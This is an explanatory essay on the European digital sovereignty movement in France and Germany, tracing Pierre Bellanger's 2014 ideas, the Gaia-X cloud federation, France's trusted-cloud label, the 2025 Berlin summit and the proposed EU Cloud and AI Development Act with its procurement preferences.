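# The European digital sovereignty camp and AI: France and Germany from 2014 to 2026

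## The idea of digital sovereignty and Pierre Bellanger's book of 2014

A movement of politicians, company founders and writers, strongest in France and Germany, argues that Europe must stop depending on American and Chinese technology. Since about 2023 its main concern has been artificial intelligence (AI). Its members believe that a country which rents its computing from abroad loses income and control over its citizens' data, and may lose the service if a foreign government orders it cut off. They do not form a party. In the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the centrist Philippe Latombe chaired an inquiry for which a Green deputy, Cyrielle Chatelain, wrote the report. The inquiry heard 112 people and in July 2026 found that France was "vassalised", according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich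 Merz have taken up the theme, as have the founders of AI companies such as Mistral. Industry has its own campaign, EuroStack, which Vie publique's *Observatoire de la souveraineté numérique* describes as an attempt to offer a complete set of European cloud services.

In this view, Europe lacks digital sovereignty, the ability of a state, firm or person to make its own decisions about the digital technology it depends on. The French term, "souveraineté numérique", and the German term, "Digitale Souveränität", have slightly different emphases.

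French officials usually start with the state when they discuss digital sovereignty. The prime minister's circular of February 2026 on public purchasing, which a witness quoted to the Assemblée nationale (2026), describes a nation's capacity to act autonomously in its strategic domains by controlling its dependence on non-European suppliers, from hardware to services. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur la souveraineté numérique* (Longuet, 2019), published for the Sénat, the upper house, records testimony from Claire Landais, the head of the government's defence and security secretariat, who went through the state's old monopolies one by one. Landais noted that Facebook already vouched for people's identity on other websites and that some American companies wanted the right to strike back at hackers themselves.

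German usage puts more emphasis on choice. In 2022 the federal government included sovereignty for individuals as well as for the country among its aims, and named open-source software as one means to it. In this view, an authority or a firm is sovereign if it has real alternatives and can change supplier, so an American product may be acceptable as long as the customer can leave. French usage differs only in emphasis. *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne* (Warsmann and Latombe, 2021) adopted three principles from the then head of the French state's IT directorate that also fit the German view: freedom to choose, enough in-house skill to judge the choice, and the ability to reverse it.

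### Layers, laws and three questions

An AI service has several layers: chips, data centres, cloud software, models and applications. An assistant that a French ministry buys from a firm in Lyon might run in an Amazon data centre, on chips designed in California and made in Taiwan. Amazon is one of the few very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, under a licence that its maker sets. Some models are both, but many frontier models can only be used through their maker's servers.

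Because of the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, a cloud provider's nationality can matter more than the location of its data centres. Microsoft had refused to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland, and Congress settled the question while the case was before the Supreme Court. With a warrant or similar order, American authorities can now demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction even if the data are stored abroad. Encryption protects European customers if only they hold the keys, but a cloud service that processes the data, as an AI model does, normally needs the data in readable form.

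Three questions therefore apply to each case: who owns and supplies each layer, whose law applies to it, and what happens if the supplier withdraws. The answers do not always agree. An American open-weight model on a French university's own computer has a foreign maker, yet the CLOUD Act gives no access to what students type into it, and the copy keeps working if the maker stops publishing. A French application in an American cloud has a French owner, but it is exposed to American law and to the cloud provider's withdrawal.

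### Bellanger's argument

Pierre Bellanger's *La souveraineté numérique* (2014) is the book most often associated with the French term. Bellanger came out of the illegal "free radio" movement of the 1970s and founded Skyrock, a national station for teenagers. The book's thesis, as summarised on its back cover, is that globalisation devastated the working classes and the internet will devour the middle classes. In January 2014 he explained his reasoning to a committee of senators, whose record appears in the Sénat's *L'Europe au secours de l'Internet*.

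Bellanger argued that the internet replaces the existing economy rather than adding to it, because networks grow in value faster than they grow in size. He relied on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value rises with the square of the number of machines in it. Going from ten machines to eleven, for example, raises the value from 100 to 121, or 21 percent. He also cited Moore's law on the doubling of chip power and a claim that algorithms improve 43 times faster than processors. That figure goes back to the mathematician Martin Grötschel's comparison of old and new software on a single planning problem and is not a general law.

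From this he derived the idea of a new kind of company, the "résogiciel", a blend of the French words for network and software. Bellanger defined it as a closed network of services that covers more and more needs, with each service gaining value from the others it connects to. In his example, once drivers choose a car for its operating system, the owner of that system sees where everyone is going, can steer traffic, and takes the profit, while the carmaker builds only the body. IBM had lost out to Microsoft in the same way. An insurer or a bank that sees part of a customer's life cannot match the prices of a rival that sees all of it.

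Value and jobs therefore leave the country along with the data. Bellanger told the senators that the internet destroys four jobs for each one it creates. In 2019 he answered the standard objection that new jobs replace old ones by saying that the destruction and the creation can happen in different places, with the social networks in California and the layoffs in Picardy.

Bellanger argues that power also shifts to whoever runs the integrated network, because the operator writes the terms of use, which matter more to users than national law. In 2019 he told the senators that the platform had refused a large French bank's app update, with a message from Dublin objecting to its encryption. This is the most concrete part of his case, because it relies on who has the power to refuse and not on a forecast about employment.

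The cataclysm Bellanger expected "within a short time" has not appeared in French unemployment, which fell from around 10 percent in 2014 to a little over 7 percent in 2023, though this does not prove that the middle classes are safe. The evidence better supports his claim about value. In *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée*, Krim (2023) found that in October 2022 American companies made up 54 percent of the total worldwide value of start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, while French companies made up 1.5 percent.

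Bellanger asked for four things in 2014. The law should give people ownership of their data, as copyright gives songwriters ownership of their songs. European data should stay on servers in Europe. A "dataxe" should fall on personal data leaving the continent. And the state should support a national résogiciel, perhaps an alliance of telephone operators with other firms. The rapporteur, Catherine Morin-Desailly, doubted most of it. She objected that ownership would turn personal data into goods for sale, and that a tax on outgoing data would oblige the state to inspect private traffic. Bellanger replied that customs officers would read only a label on the outside of each digital envelope. But the officers would then have to either trust the sender's label or open the envelope. Morin-Desailly also pointed out that American law could already reach European data, and the CLOUD Act made this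 hard to dispute four years later. Servers in Europe keep data out of reach of American law only if a company outside US jurisdiction runs them.

AI was not part of the argument Bellanger gave to the Sénat in 2014, and it does not appear on the book's back cover. He spoke of algorithms, connected cars and machines replacing supermarket cashiers. By 2019 he was talking about learning machines, which he compared to racing cars whose engines become more powerful as their fuel tanks get bigger, with data as the fuel. The comparison extends his theory to AI fairly easily, but it leaves out the chips and electricity used to train a frontier model.

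### A republic made of code

Bellanger sets out the programme most fully in a later essay, *Comment gagner une guerre perdue*, written for a French journal of security studies. He describes a country already conquered without a fight, with its data abroad and its systems under foreign control. His model for recovery is the National Council of the Resistance, which drew up a plan for post-war France in March 1944, though he writes that such a programme today would be a computer program.

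A nation needs a people, a territory, a border and a common rule, and he looks for a digital equivalent of each. People and territory are the data. Here he dropped his earlier demand for private ownership. Personal data are not a bag of marbles, each telling about one person, but a ball of wool: an appointment informs on everyone who attends it. The data of all citizens therefore form an undivided national commons. The border is encryption, which controls who can read what. The common rule is code, in the shape of an operating system that runs the country's machines and does the work of a constitution. Seven emergency measures were to start the process:

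1. Keep servers, algorithms and data on national or European territory, legally as well as physically.
2. Place digital service platforms under national law.
3. Recognise citizens' data as an indivisible whole and a sovereign common good.
4. Make free software, whose code anyone may read, change and share, the general rule in public administration.
5. Introduce sovereign encryption for the data of citizens, authorities and companies.
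6. Set up a controlled and secure registry of internet addresses.
7. Build a free and sovereign network operating system out of free software.

Bellanger's book treats AI mainly as a weapon. He expects a "predictive war" in which learning machines compare their forecasts with events and correct themselves, and the side that predicts furthest ahead wins. These machines need what he calls total intelligence, the continuous processing of all information flows, civilian and military together.

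### Who guards the commons?

That demand is hard to reconcile with the promise to protect citizens. The ball of wool is a good argument against leaving everything to individual consent, but not for state control of the encryption. If a friend uploads an address book, the people in it have not consented, and Bellanger told senators that till receipts can be used to predict a person's risk of colon cancer. He would let individuals keep their rights to correct and erase data, and he imagined the French data-protection authority becoming an agency for the commons. But the essay's theory of war gives the army a reason to ask for everything, and the essay names no court or independent keyholder that could refuse.

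Gérard Longuet, the conservative rapporteur of the 2019 inquiry, said Bellanger was remarkably trusting of the state for the founder of a free radio station. Bellanger answered that he preferred control by a state in which he could vote. When Longuet asked whether people could opt out, Bellanger in effect said no, citing seat belts and vaccination and arguing that in a democracy people may harm themselves but not others.

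Free-software and digital-rights circles start from the individual rather than the state. Framabook, the publishing arm of the free-software association Framasoft, holds that the data people produce belong to them by right, and calls for a decentralised internet. *La souveraineté numérique sans l'État* (Noro, 2023) traces a similar idea of individual sovereignty through the internet's pioneers and the users of encryption. This approach handles shared data less well than Bellanger's, but it leaves no common store of data for a government that turns hostile to exploit. The commons would protect users from both Google and the Interior Ministry if they held the keys themselves, but only from Google if the state held them.

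### Could France have built an operating system?

The French state could probably develop an operating system for its own offices. The Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems, is free to use, and Bellanger could cite the gendarmerie, which had developed its tools from free software. In April 2026 the French government told its ministries to plan how to end their non-European dependencies, as part of an effort that includes moving from Windows to Linux.

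An operating system for the whole society would be harder to establish. In Bellanger's own theory, each service gains value from the services around it, so a newcomer with few applications would lose to Android and Apple however good its code was. Microsoft, with far more money than any French agency, failed to establish a third system for phones. The hardware would also have stayed foreign. A witness before the Assemblée nationale acknowledged in 2026 that neither France nor Europe has sovereignty over computers and smartphones. In 2019 Bellanger himself made a more modest proposal, that France keep American and Chinese phones but require their makers to build French rules into the software.

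Tariq Krim founded the web company Netvibes and then Jolicloud, which made a Linux-based operating system, so he knows from practice how hard it is to build one. In 2014 he wrote *Les développeurs, un atout pour la France* for the government. Krim blames France's digital dependence on a series of French mistakes rather than on the conquest Bellanger describes. In his view, the state and large companies handed software development to consultancies and lost the people who could build things. Governments then encouraged start-ups whose growth depended on American clouds and advertising. If he is right, a sovereign operating system would have run short of engineers and product designers before it ran short of money, and the government could not have supplied them by decree.

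Krim's minimum requirement is resilience, meaning a basic service that keeps running through cyberattacks, jamming or cut cables. His example is Ukraine, which moved the core of its digital state to Amazon and Microsoft before the war. A foreign cloud can protect a state's records from missiles, but it also gives the cloud's owners some power over whether that state survives.

### Open sovereignty or a fortress

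Bellanger denies that he wants to close France off. He told the senators that North Korea is sovereign too, but he calls for an "open sovereignty" because he believes open systems always beat closed ones on a network. France would share its operating system with European and African partners and keep only the encryption keys to itself. Foreign firms could enter if they met French rules, much as imported toys must carry a European label.

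The principle contradicts Bellanger's own diagnosis, in which the résogiciels are closed systems and win. It also fits poorly with the example of China. Bellanger calls China's sealed network vulnerable, but Warsmann and Latombe name China and the United States as the two powers that have built digital sovereignty. Bellanger also assured the inquiry that foreign companies had accepted such rules wherever a country imposed them. But Russia blocked LinkedIn, as his essay mentions, and it did so because LinkedIn would not move Russian users' data to Russia.

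"Open" here refers to the code. Data would be controlled at national borders, even within the European Union. For a German company to do business in France, the French data agency and a German counterpart would need an agreement, whereas today one European regulation covers both countries. A week after Bellanger spoke to the Sénat committee, Bernard Benhamou, a former government delegate for internet use, warned it against barriers that would "balkanise" the internet. He also defended net neutrality, the rule that operators treat all traffic alike, which Bellanger had attacked as an ideology that kept telephone companies from becoming résogiciels. Benhamou later ran the Institut de la souveraineté numérique, so this was a disagreement between two supporters of digital sovereignty.

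### How the phrase reached parliament

Benhamou had written on sovereignty and digital networks with Laurent Sorbier in 2006, but the phrase spread only after Bellanger's book. A conference in 2014 led to the founding of the institute. The digital law of October 2016 then required a report on creating a "Commissariat à la souveraineté numérique", similar to the body Bellanger had proposed to develop the operating system. The government dropped the idea, and the operating system never appeared. In 2019 the Sénat opened its inquiry on the conservative group's initiative, with a Socialist as chair, and called Bellanger as its first witness.

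By 2021 the deputies Warsmann and Latombe were still using Bellanger's phrase "digital sovereignty", but they had dropped most of his idea of a republic. They thought absolute autonomy impossible and sought to reduce particular dependencies. Like Bellanger, they wanted public bodies to use free software unless they could justify an exception. They also wanted those bodies to favour French or European suppliers, and asked for safeguards in the governance of Gaia-X, the Franco-German cloud project, so that it would not help already dominant companies grow.

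## Gaia-X, the Franco-German cloud project

Gaia-X was less than two years old when Warsmann and Latombe asked for those safeguards in 2021. The German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, had presented it in Dortmund in October 2019 with the support of his French counterpart, Bruno Le Maire. In June 2020 the two ministers introduced 22 founding members, eleven from each country, which set up an association in Brussels to run the project. European companies were keeping more and more of their data with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, where it was expensive to move out and could be subject to American law.

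AI was part of the reasoning early on. In his industrial strategy of February 2019, Altmaier warned that Europe would lose more than half of the value in car-making if the AI platform for self-driving came from the United States and the battery from Asia. This is close to Bellanger's example of the carmaker who builds only the body. A model that predicts when a machine will fail has to learn from records of past failures. German manufacturers together own many such records, but each firm has too few and hesitates to give them to a competitor or to a cloud company that also sells AI. If firms could pool their records on terms they controlled, and had European computing capacity to process them, they would have training data that Californian companies lacked.

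This argument works better for factories than for chatbots. Developers trained large language models mostly on text from the web, and above all they needed chips and electricity, which Gaia-X was never meant to supply. The hope that shared data will support AI has survived. The European Commission's *Looking back at GAIA X Summit 2025* (2025) quotes Thibault Kleiner, a Commission director, calling for a European data ecosystem "that will power AI".

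### Common rules for separate clouds

Gaia-X is a federation. The association writes common rules and publishes software that checks whether a service follows them. It owns no data centres and sells no cloud service. A provider describes its service in a standard machine-readable form, stating who runs it, where it stores data, which security certificates it holds and how a customer can leave. The provider signs the description cryptographically, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. A "digital clearing house", one of several linked checking services, then compares the description with the rules and issues a digital certificate.

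Every Gaia-X participant must meet a basic standard. Three optional labels have stricter requirements, and an assessor must check the evidence for Labels 2 and 3 by hand. Label 3 also requires the provider's headquarters to be in the European Union, so a hyperscaler such as Amazon can take part but cannot earn the top label.

The other half of the project consists of data spaces, in which organisations from one sector agree on formats and conditions for exchanging data. Suppose a firm near Stuttgart makes brake discs and wants to share production data with a carmaker so they can trace a defect together. A clearing house first checks the firm's company registration and issues it a signed credential. The firm then lists its data in a catalogue, on the condition that the user uses the readings only to trace defects and deletes them after a year. The carmaker's software finds the entry, and each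 company's software checks the other's credential. If both sides accept the terms, programs called connectors record the agreement, and the readings go directly from one company to the other, so the association never holds them. The supplier can keep these readings in an American cloud and still choose a Label 3 provider for its secret designs.

Catena-X, the car industry's data space, which BMW, SAP and others founded in 2021, works similarly. The supplier is better protected than if it emailed a spreadsheet, but the protection weakens once the data arrive. Someone at the carmaker can still copy a table, and the supplier would then have to rely on its contract. If the carmaker has trained a model on the readings, deleting them a year later does not remove their effect on the model.

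### The dispute over American and Chinese members

Politicians had promised a more ambitious project. According to Urgent Communications' *Cloud burst*, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2020 that the EU would build a European cloud based on Gaia-X. Yann Lechelle, who then ran Scaleway, a French cloud company that co-founded Gaia-X, heard people call the project an "Airbus of the cloud", a sovereign cloud and a "metacloud" in its first months. Members who disagreed about what they were building were also likely to disagree about whom to admit.

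In Scaleway's *Full steam ahead towards a true multi-cloud offering*, Lechelle says that he had said he would leave if non-European companies got a part in governing the association, and that he used his veto to stop it. Those companies could still become ordinary members. According to Scaleway's *GAIA-X evolutions*, the board admitted 212 new members in spring 2021. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Huawei and Alibaba all joined the project. Lechelle accepted that American cloud companies had a place in it, but he wanted to keep out firms in which a foreign government held shares. He named Palantir and Huawei, though Huawei says that its employees own it. The board did not exclude firms on the basis of foreign government shareholding.

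Lechelle's most persuasive complaint is that large foreign companies sent the technical committees more proposals and comments than small European ones could answer, and so gained influence over the standards without needing a vote on the board. Gaia-X held about 100 meetings a month, and Scaleway had only 400 employees. In the June 2021 board election, the French providers Scaleway and Outscale lost their seats, leaving OVH as the only cloud provider on the board, alongside four telephone operators. Three trade associations with non-European members also won seats, which Lechelle complains gave those members direct access to the political governance of Gaia-X. InCyber's *Scaleway slams the door on Gaia-X* reports that American and Chinese companies also sat on the board themselves, without votes. Lechelle does not mention such seats, though he had been on the board and had every reason to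 do so.

On 18 November 2021, as Gaia-X's annual summit opened, Scaleway announced that it would not renew its membership. Clever Cloud, another French provider, stayed but warned that more departures could follow. Its spokesperson said in Computer Weekly's *Growing pains* that the goal of a "European data ecosystem" had become "a data ecosystem in Europe". The team behind Sovereign Cloud Stack, a German open-source project, also stayed. In *SCS*, Urban, Kronlage-Dammers and colleagues (2021) acknowledged Scaleway's disappointment at the slow progress but thought the summit had shown how federated data exchange could work. Gaia-X had 310 members that month and about 250 in more recent counts.

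Gaia-X's chief executive at the time, Francesco Bonfiglio, replied to Scaleway that the association did not discriminate among members and that its rules followed EU competition law. René Buest of the consultancy Gartner thought Gaia-X needed foreign companies because, in his view, all the good cloud technology came from America or Asia. In the AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, an insider also defends open membership, but says that lobbies inside and outside the association removed or weakened its requirements.

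The legal defence is only partly convincing. EU competition guidelines treat open participation as the safe way for competitors to write standards together, but they do not forbid every restriction, and Gaia-X did keep its board European. The insider also concedes much of what Lechelle said about influence. The two differ over the remedy, where Lechelle's other argument may matter more than the one about membership. He doubted that voluntary rules could free customers at all. Microsoft and Google had signed up no services to an earlier voluntary code on switching between clouds, and Amazon had signed up three. Lechelle wanted legislation, including on the fees that providers charge customers for taking their data out. The EU has since passed such a law, the Data Act, which is due to abolish switching charges from January 2027.

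Other critics rejected the project altogether. Milis (2020), in *Is Gaia-X Doomed to Fail?*, written for a network of free-market think tanks, considered digital sovereignty the wrong goal and doubted that it would help new companies or consumers. The Dutch software developer Bert Hubert accepts the goal of a European cloud but thinks Gaia-X hinders it. *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned*, on berthub.eu, quotes the Gaia-X association's reply that the plan "was never 'An EU Cloud'". The technical documents support this, but von der Leyen had told the European Parliament otherwise, and anyone who believed her had reason to feel let down.

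### Budgets, services and the state of the project in 2026

The association is funded mainly by membership fees, while public money has gone to projects that apply its rules. The German economy ministry set aside close to €200 million for such projects in a competition it opened in 2021. By comparison, American cloud companies invested €12 billion in Europe in a single year, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Struggle to Reverse Market Share Losses* (2021). John Dinsdale, an analyst at the firm, likened Gaia-X to King Canute trying to stop the tide. Gaia-X needs far less money because it writes rules rather than building data centres, but this also meant it could not close the gap in capacity.

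Usable results came slowly. Forrester's *Gaia-X Is Back, But Only Adoption Will Signal Success* describes an empty service catalogue and then, at the end of 2022, a demonstration with more than 170 service descriptions. By November 2025, six years after Altmaier's announcement, a catalogue run by European cloud providers listed over 600 services from 15 companies. None of the first five companies to offer services with Label 3 was German. Cloud Temple, OVHcloud and Thésée DataCenter are French, and Opiquad and Seeweb are Italian.

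By mid-2025 there were also more than 180 data spaces, though that number does not measure how much data companies exchange through them. Ulrich Ahle, who succeeded Bonfiglio, points to such projects as proof that Gaia-X has not failed. In October 2026, however, he said in El Español's *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (2026) that data spaces had to survive when the public money ran out. If their members will not pay for them, the number of data spaces reflects subsidies more than demand.

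Gaia-X (2026) reported that in April 2026 the participating governments declared the building phase over and called for large-scale adoption. By November the association had a new chief executive, and Europe's pandemic recovery funds were running out. According to El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026), the association has given lower priority to connecting data spaces, one of its founding aims. In 2027 it wants to bring its existing technology into everyday use and apply it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. This makes some sense, since an agent that orders parts from another company's agent needs a way to verify the other party. The Vienna summit where the association presented these plans still drew 400 participants from more than 30 countries, according to Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer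 aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026).

### Ownership, law and withdrawal

Gaia-X does best on jurisdiction. A customer who chooses a Label 3 service knows that the provider is headquartered in the EU, which removes the most direct route for an American order under the CLOUD Act. Other foreign orders are still possible. In 2025 an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud, which also operates in Canada, to hand over data stored in France and elsewhere.

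Customers can see from the Gaia-X descriptions who runs a service, but the descriptions do not change who owns the layers beneath it. A French cloud with a Gaia-X label can run on American chips. This is a large gap for AI users, because chips are the part Europe finds hardest to replace.

If a supplier withdraws, the portability rules make it easier for customers to move, provided that another supplier has spare capacity. A small company can probably find a substitute. A ministry that has built its work around Microsoft's office software and AI assistant would need an equivalent product and enough machines to run it, which a Gaia-X label does not provide. The original plan for a federated cloud, with many small providers working together like one large one, might have helped, but Gaia-X scaled it back.

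### The French "trusted cloud"

While still promoting Gaia-X, France adopted a second approach in its national cloud strategy of May 2021, which introduced the label "cloud de confiance", or trusted cloud. Ifri's *The Changing Landscape of European Cloud Computing* (2021) examines the strategy alongside Gaia-X. The label is open to European companies that run American software under licence, in their own data centres and with their own staff. To earn it, they must pass the French cybersecurity agency's demanding security certification, SecNumCloud, which also limits foreign shareholdings. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to offer Microsoft's services in this way. Thales used S3NS to offer Google's, and S3NS obtained the certification in December 2025.

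This is attractive to a hospital because its staff keep the programs they know and a company under French control holds the patient records. Under Gaia-X, the hospital would have had to choose from a catalogue of separate services, most with fewer functions.

Jean-Paul Smets, who founded the French free-software company Nexedi, objects that the trusted cloud trades autonomy for certified trust. The certificate is evidence that the operator is secure and legally protected, but it does not give the operator the right to develop Microsoft's or Google's software on its own. If the licensor stopped sending updates, the service would become outdated and unsafe. The licence fees also still go to the United States, which was Bellanger's original complaint.

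No European cloud is fully autonomous, as defenders of the trusted cloud can point out, since even those built on free software use foreign processors. But installed processors keep working after their maker stops deliveries, and a European team can repair free software itself. Smets is therefore right about the risk of a foreign supplier withdrawing, while the trusted cloud deals well with the narrower worry about American courts.

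The two approaches came up again in the Brussels negotiations over an EU-wide cloud certificate. EUISS (2025), the EU's foreign-policy institute, describes a Commission request that providers at the highest level have European headquarters and majority European ownership. Such a rule would exclude Google from that level but could admit its venture with Thales.

### The hyperscalers' share of the market

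Synergy Research Group's published figures do not include one for 2019. The nearest, for the third quarter of 2020, gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 66 percent of the European cloud market. Their share was 72 percent in the second quarter of 2022, according to Synergy's *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (2022), and 70 percent according to its *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). The most recent figure, "more than 70 percent", comes from a Commission draft of June 2026 cited in Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026). Synergy first put European providers' 2022 share at 13 percent and later revised it to 15 percent, so a difference of two points means little.

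Gaia-X probably had little effect on European providers' share of the cloud market. Most of the decline came before the association existed, with their share falling from 29 percent in 2017, by the later estimate, to under 16 percent in 2020. It levelled off around 2022, when the Gaia-X catalogue was barely in use. European providers' revenues more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the whole market grew sixfold. By 2025 the American companies were investing about €10 billion in Europe every quarter.

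Demand has begun to shift since Donald Trump's return to office. T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary, says interest in its sovereign cloud services has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. In April 2026 the Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, including one to Scaleway.

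## The Berlin summit of 2025 and the demand to buy European

The sovereignty camp now most wants governments to buy from European suppliers, and the Commission's cloud contracts are a small example. French and German leaders began with research funding. In his Sorbonne speech of September 2017, Emmanuel Macron named digital technology as one of six keys to European sovereignty and proposed a European agency for breakthrough innovation. In March 2018, after a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani, he promised €1.5 billion for AI by 2022. Germany's AI strategy followed that November, with €3 billion up to 2025 and the slogan "AI made in Germany". It focused mainly on keeping German industry competitive.

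From 2019, the French and German governments spoke about digital sovereignty in increasingly similar terms. In November 2019, Chancellor Angela Merkel told German employers that too many companies had handed their data to American firms, and Germany made digital sovereignty a theme of its EU presidency in 2020. ChatGPT then showed how far ahead American AI developers were, and Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 made it easier to imagine an American government using that lead as leverage. In August 2025, the Franco-German Council of Ministers announced a joint summit in Berlin.

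### What the leaders agreed in Berlin

According to a Franco-German note, the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), more than 900 people attended the Berlin summit on 18 November 2025, and nearly every member state sent a delegation. Macron described the aim as a "refusal of being a vassal". Merz was more cautious and sought independence only in areas where Europe could achieve it.

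The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) combines the French and German definitions by stating that Europe should be able to act autonomously and choose its own solutions freely. The signatories say this is not protectionism and call self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable". They want independence "where it matters most", above all in protecting Europe's most sensitive data from foreign laws. Measures "can also include" targeted public contracts that raise European suppliers' market share, but this wording does not commit governments to reserving any share of their contracts, and the declaration is not legally binding.

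Companies pledged to invest more than €12 billion in Europe's digital economy, according to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. American cloud companies were then investing about that much in Europe every four months. A few days before the summit, the German government had celebrated Google's plan to invest €5.5 billion in German data centres. Much of that money would probably go on Nvidia chips, as Blankertz (2025) points out in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*.

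### Paris and Berlin on European preference

A European preference is a rule that favours European suppliers, above all in public purchasing. Macron campaigned in 2017 for a "Buy European Act" that would reserve public contracts for companies with at least half their production in Europe. Blankertz reports that the French and German governments agreed in Berlin on the principle of a European preference in public contracts. Both governments also promised to use AI products that Mistral and the German software company SAP were planning together.

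Merz and Macron disagreed about how binding a preference for European products should be. Merz said the federal administration would rely more on European products and that the state should become an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose orders give a young company income and a reference. Any ministry can do this at its own discretion, without a law excluding foreign suppliers. Macron wanted a European rule. In early 2026, when the argument had spread to industrial policy in general, Merz preferred "made with Europe" to "made in Europe" and wanted preference only in critical sectors. Germany has more to lose from a trade conflict, since it exports roughly three times as much to the United States as France does.

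### What EuroStack asks for

The EuroStack campaign is closer to Macron's position. Its most expensive proposal appeared in early 2025, in a report by Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone for the Bertelsmann foundation. They proposed European alternatives at every layer, from raw materials and chips to AI, at a cost of €300 billion over ten years. The industry campaign around the competition economist Cristina Caffarra, whose motto is "Buy European, Sell European, Fund European", relies more on orders for European suppliers than on subsidies. In March 2025 nearly a hundred companies and associations, including Airbus and OVHcloud, asked the Commission to formally require public bodies to buy European technology.

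The case for starting with orders is fairly strong. The EU spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American IT products and services, according to a Commission strategy quoted in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a post on Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington. If a little over a tenth of that went to European companies instead, they would take in about €30 billion a year, as much as the €300 billion plan would provide. But the companies would have to cover the cost of serving customers before they could pay for new data centres. Most of the spending is also by private customers, whom procurement rules cannot bind and who would switch only if the European products were good enough.

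### How a preference would work in a tender

The European Commission proposed a law of this kind, the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, in June 2026. The Commission argues that Europe has too few data centres and that foreign governments could disrupt the services Europe rents. It wants to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The act would also change how public bodies buy, partly by giving European suppliers extra points and partly by excluding some foreign ones.

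Buyers of AI systems and innovative cloud services would have to score each offer for "Union added value", such as the use of European software, research or hardware. This criterion must be "ancillary and not decisive", and according to Inside Global Tech, the accompanying text suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

Suppose a ministry wants an AI assistant that summarises planning applications, and it offers 60 points for price, 45 for quality and 15 for Union added value. An American company scores 56, 41 and 3, a total of 100. A French company is more expensive and slightly less accurate, and scores 48, 38 and 12, a total of 98. The American company wins by 2 points, but it would have won by 11 on price and quality alone. If the French product had been a little better, the points for Union added value would have decided the contract, even though the criterion is described as "ancillary".

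The exclusions apply to cloud services, including those that AI runs on. Each member state would assess which public activities matter for "public order" and choose an assurance level for them. Other activities would need only level 1. The wording probably reflects trade law. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement requires the EU to treat American bidders like European ones in the contracts it covers, but allows exceptions for public order.

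| Level | Main requirements | Could an American hyperscaler qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Operating staff also in the EU; security certificate; safeguards against foreign access and sanctions | Possibly, through a separate "sovereign cloud" |
| 3 | European ownership and control, or a recognised partner country | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
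| 4 | European control of the provider and of how its software develops | No |

Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled company must guarantee that no law obliges it to report unexploited security flaws to its home government. Chinese law contains such an obligation, which would make it hard for Chinese providers to qualify. Level 4 addresses Smets's objection to the French "trusted cloud". Thales's venture with Google could perhaps reach level 3, because a French company controls it, but not level 4.

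If the ministry's planning work needed level 3, the American company's cloud would not qualify and the French company could win with far fewer than 98 points. A buyer may, however, ignore the levels if no adequate service exists, if a similar tender within the past year drew no suitable offers, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. A body that has to change provider would get at most twelve months, which is little time for a ministry that keeps all its files and software with one supplier.

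The law is not yet in force. Parliament and the Council must both agree to it first, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). On 11 November 2026, members of Parliament called for a law that gives Europe more control over essential technologies and helps its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress, with support from several European groups and opposition mostly from outside the EU. Financing is also an open question. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, asks in its *Cloud and AI Development Act* that the financing be "secured rather than assumed".

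### The free-traders' case

CCIA Europe wants Parliament and the Council to abandon the proposal. It is the Brussels office of an American trade association funded by its members, including Amazon and Google, so it speaks for companies that would lose contracts. Its statement, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), describes levels 3 and 4 as "closed-market requirements". The association argues that users would have fewer and less competitive products to choose from. It also argues that the 27 governments could each draw the line differently, so a provider might qualify for hospitals in one country but not in another. It would replace rules about a company's origin with technical security tests that anyone can pass.

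Peters gives no estimate of the extra cost. The best evidence on prices comes from other industries. In 2020 Gary Hufbauer and Euijin Jung of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank that favours open trade, estimated that US rules on buying American probably cost taxpayers more than $250,000 a year for each job saved. That is a serious warning about using public contracts to create jobs, but it applies less to cloud services, where three American companies already dominate and Europe's stated purpose is to keep hospitals and ministries running.

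Other free-traders, with no cloud services to sell, made a similar case against ownership rules in the planned EU cloud certificate. Economists at the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank with core funding from Sweden's Free Enterprise Foundation, argued that the rules would raise costs for the many European companies that use cloud services. The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland were among the governments that objected to the rules in 2022. All three have open economies, and Ireland also hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies.

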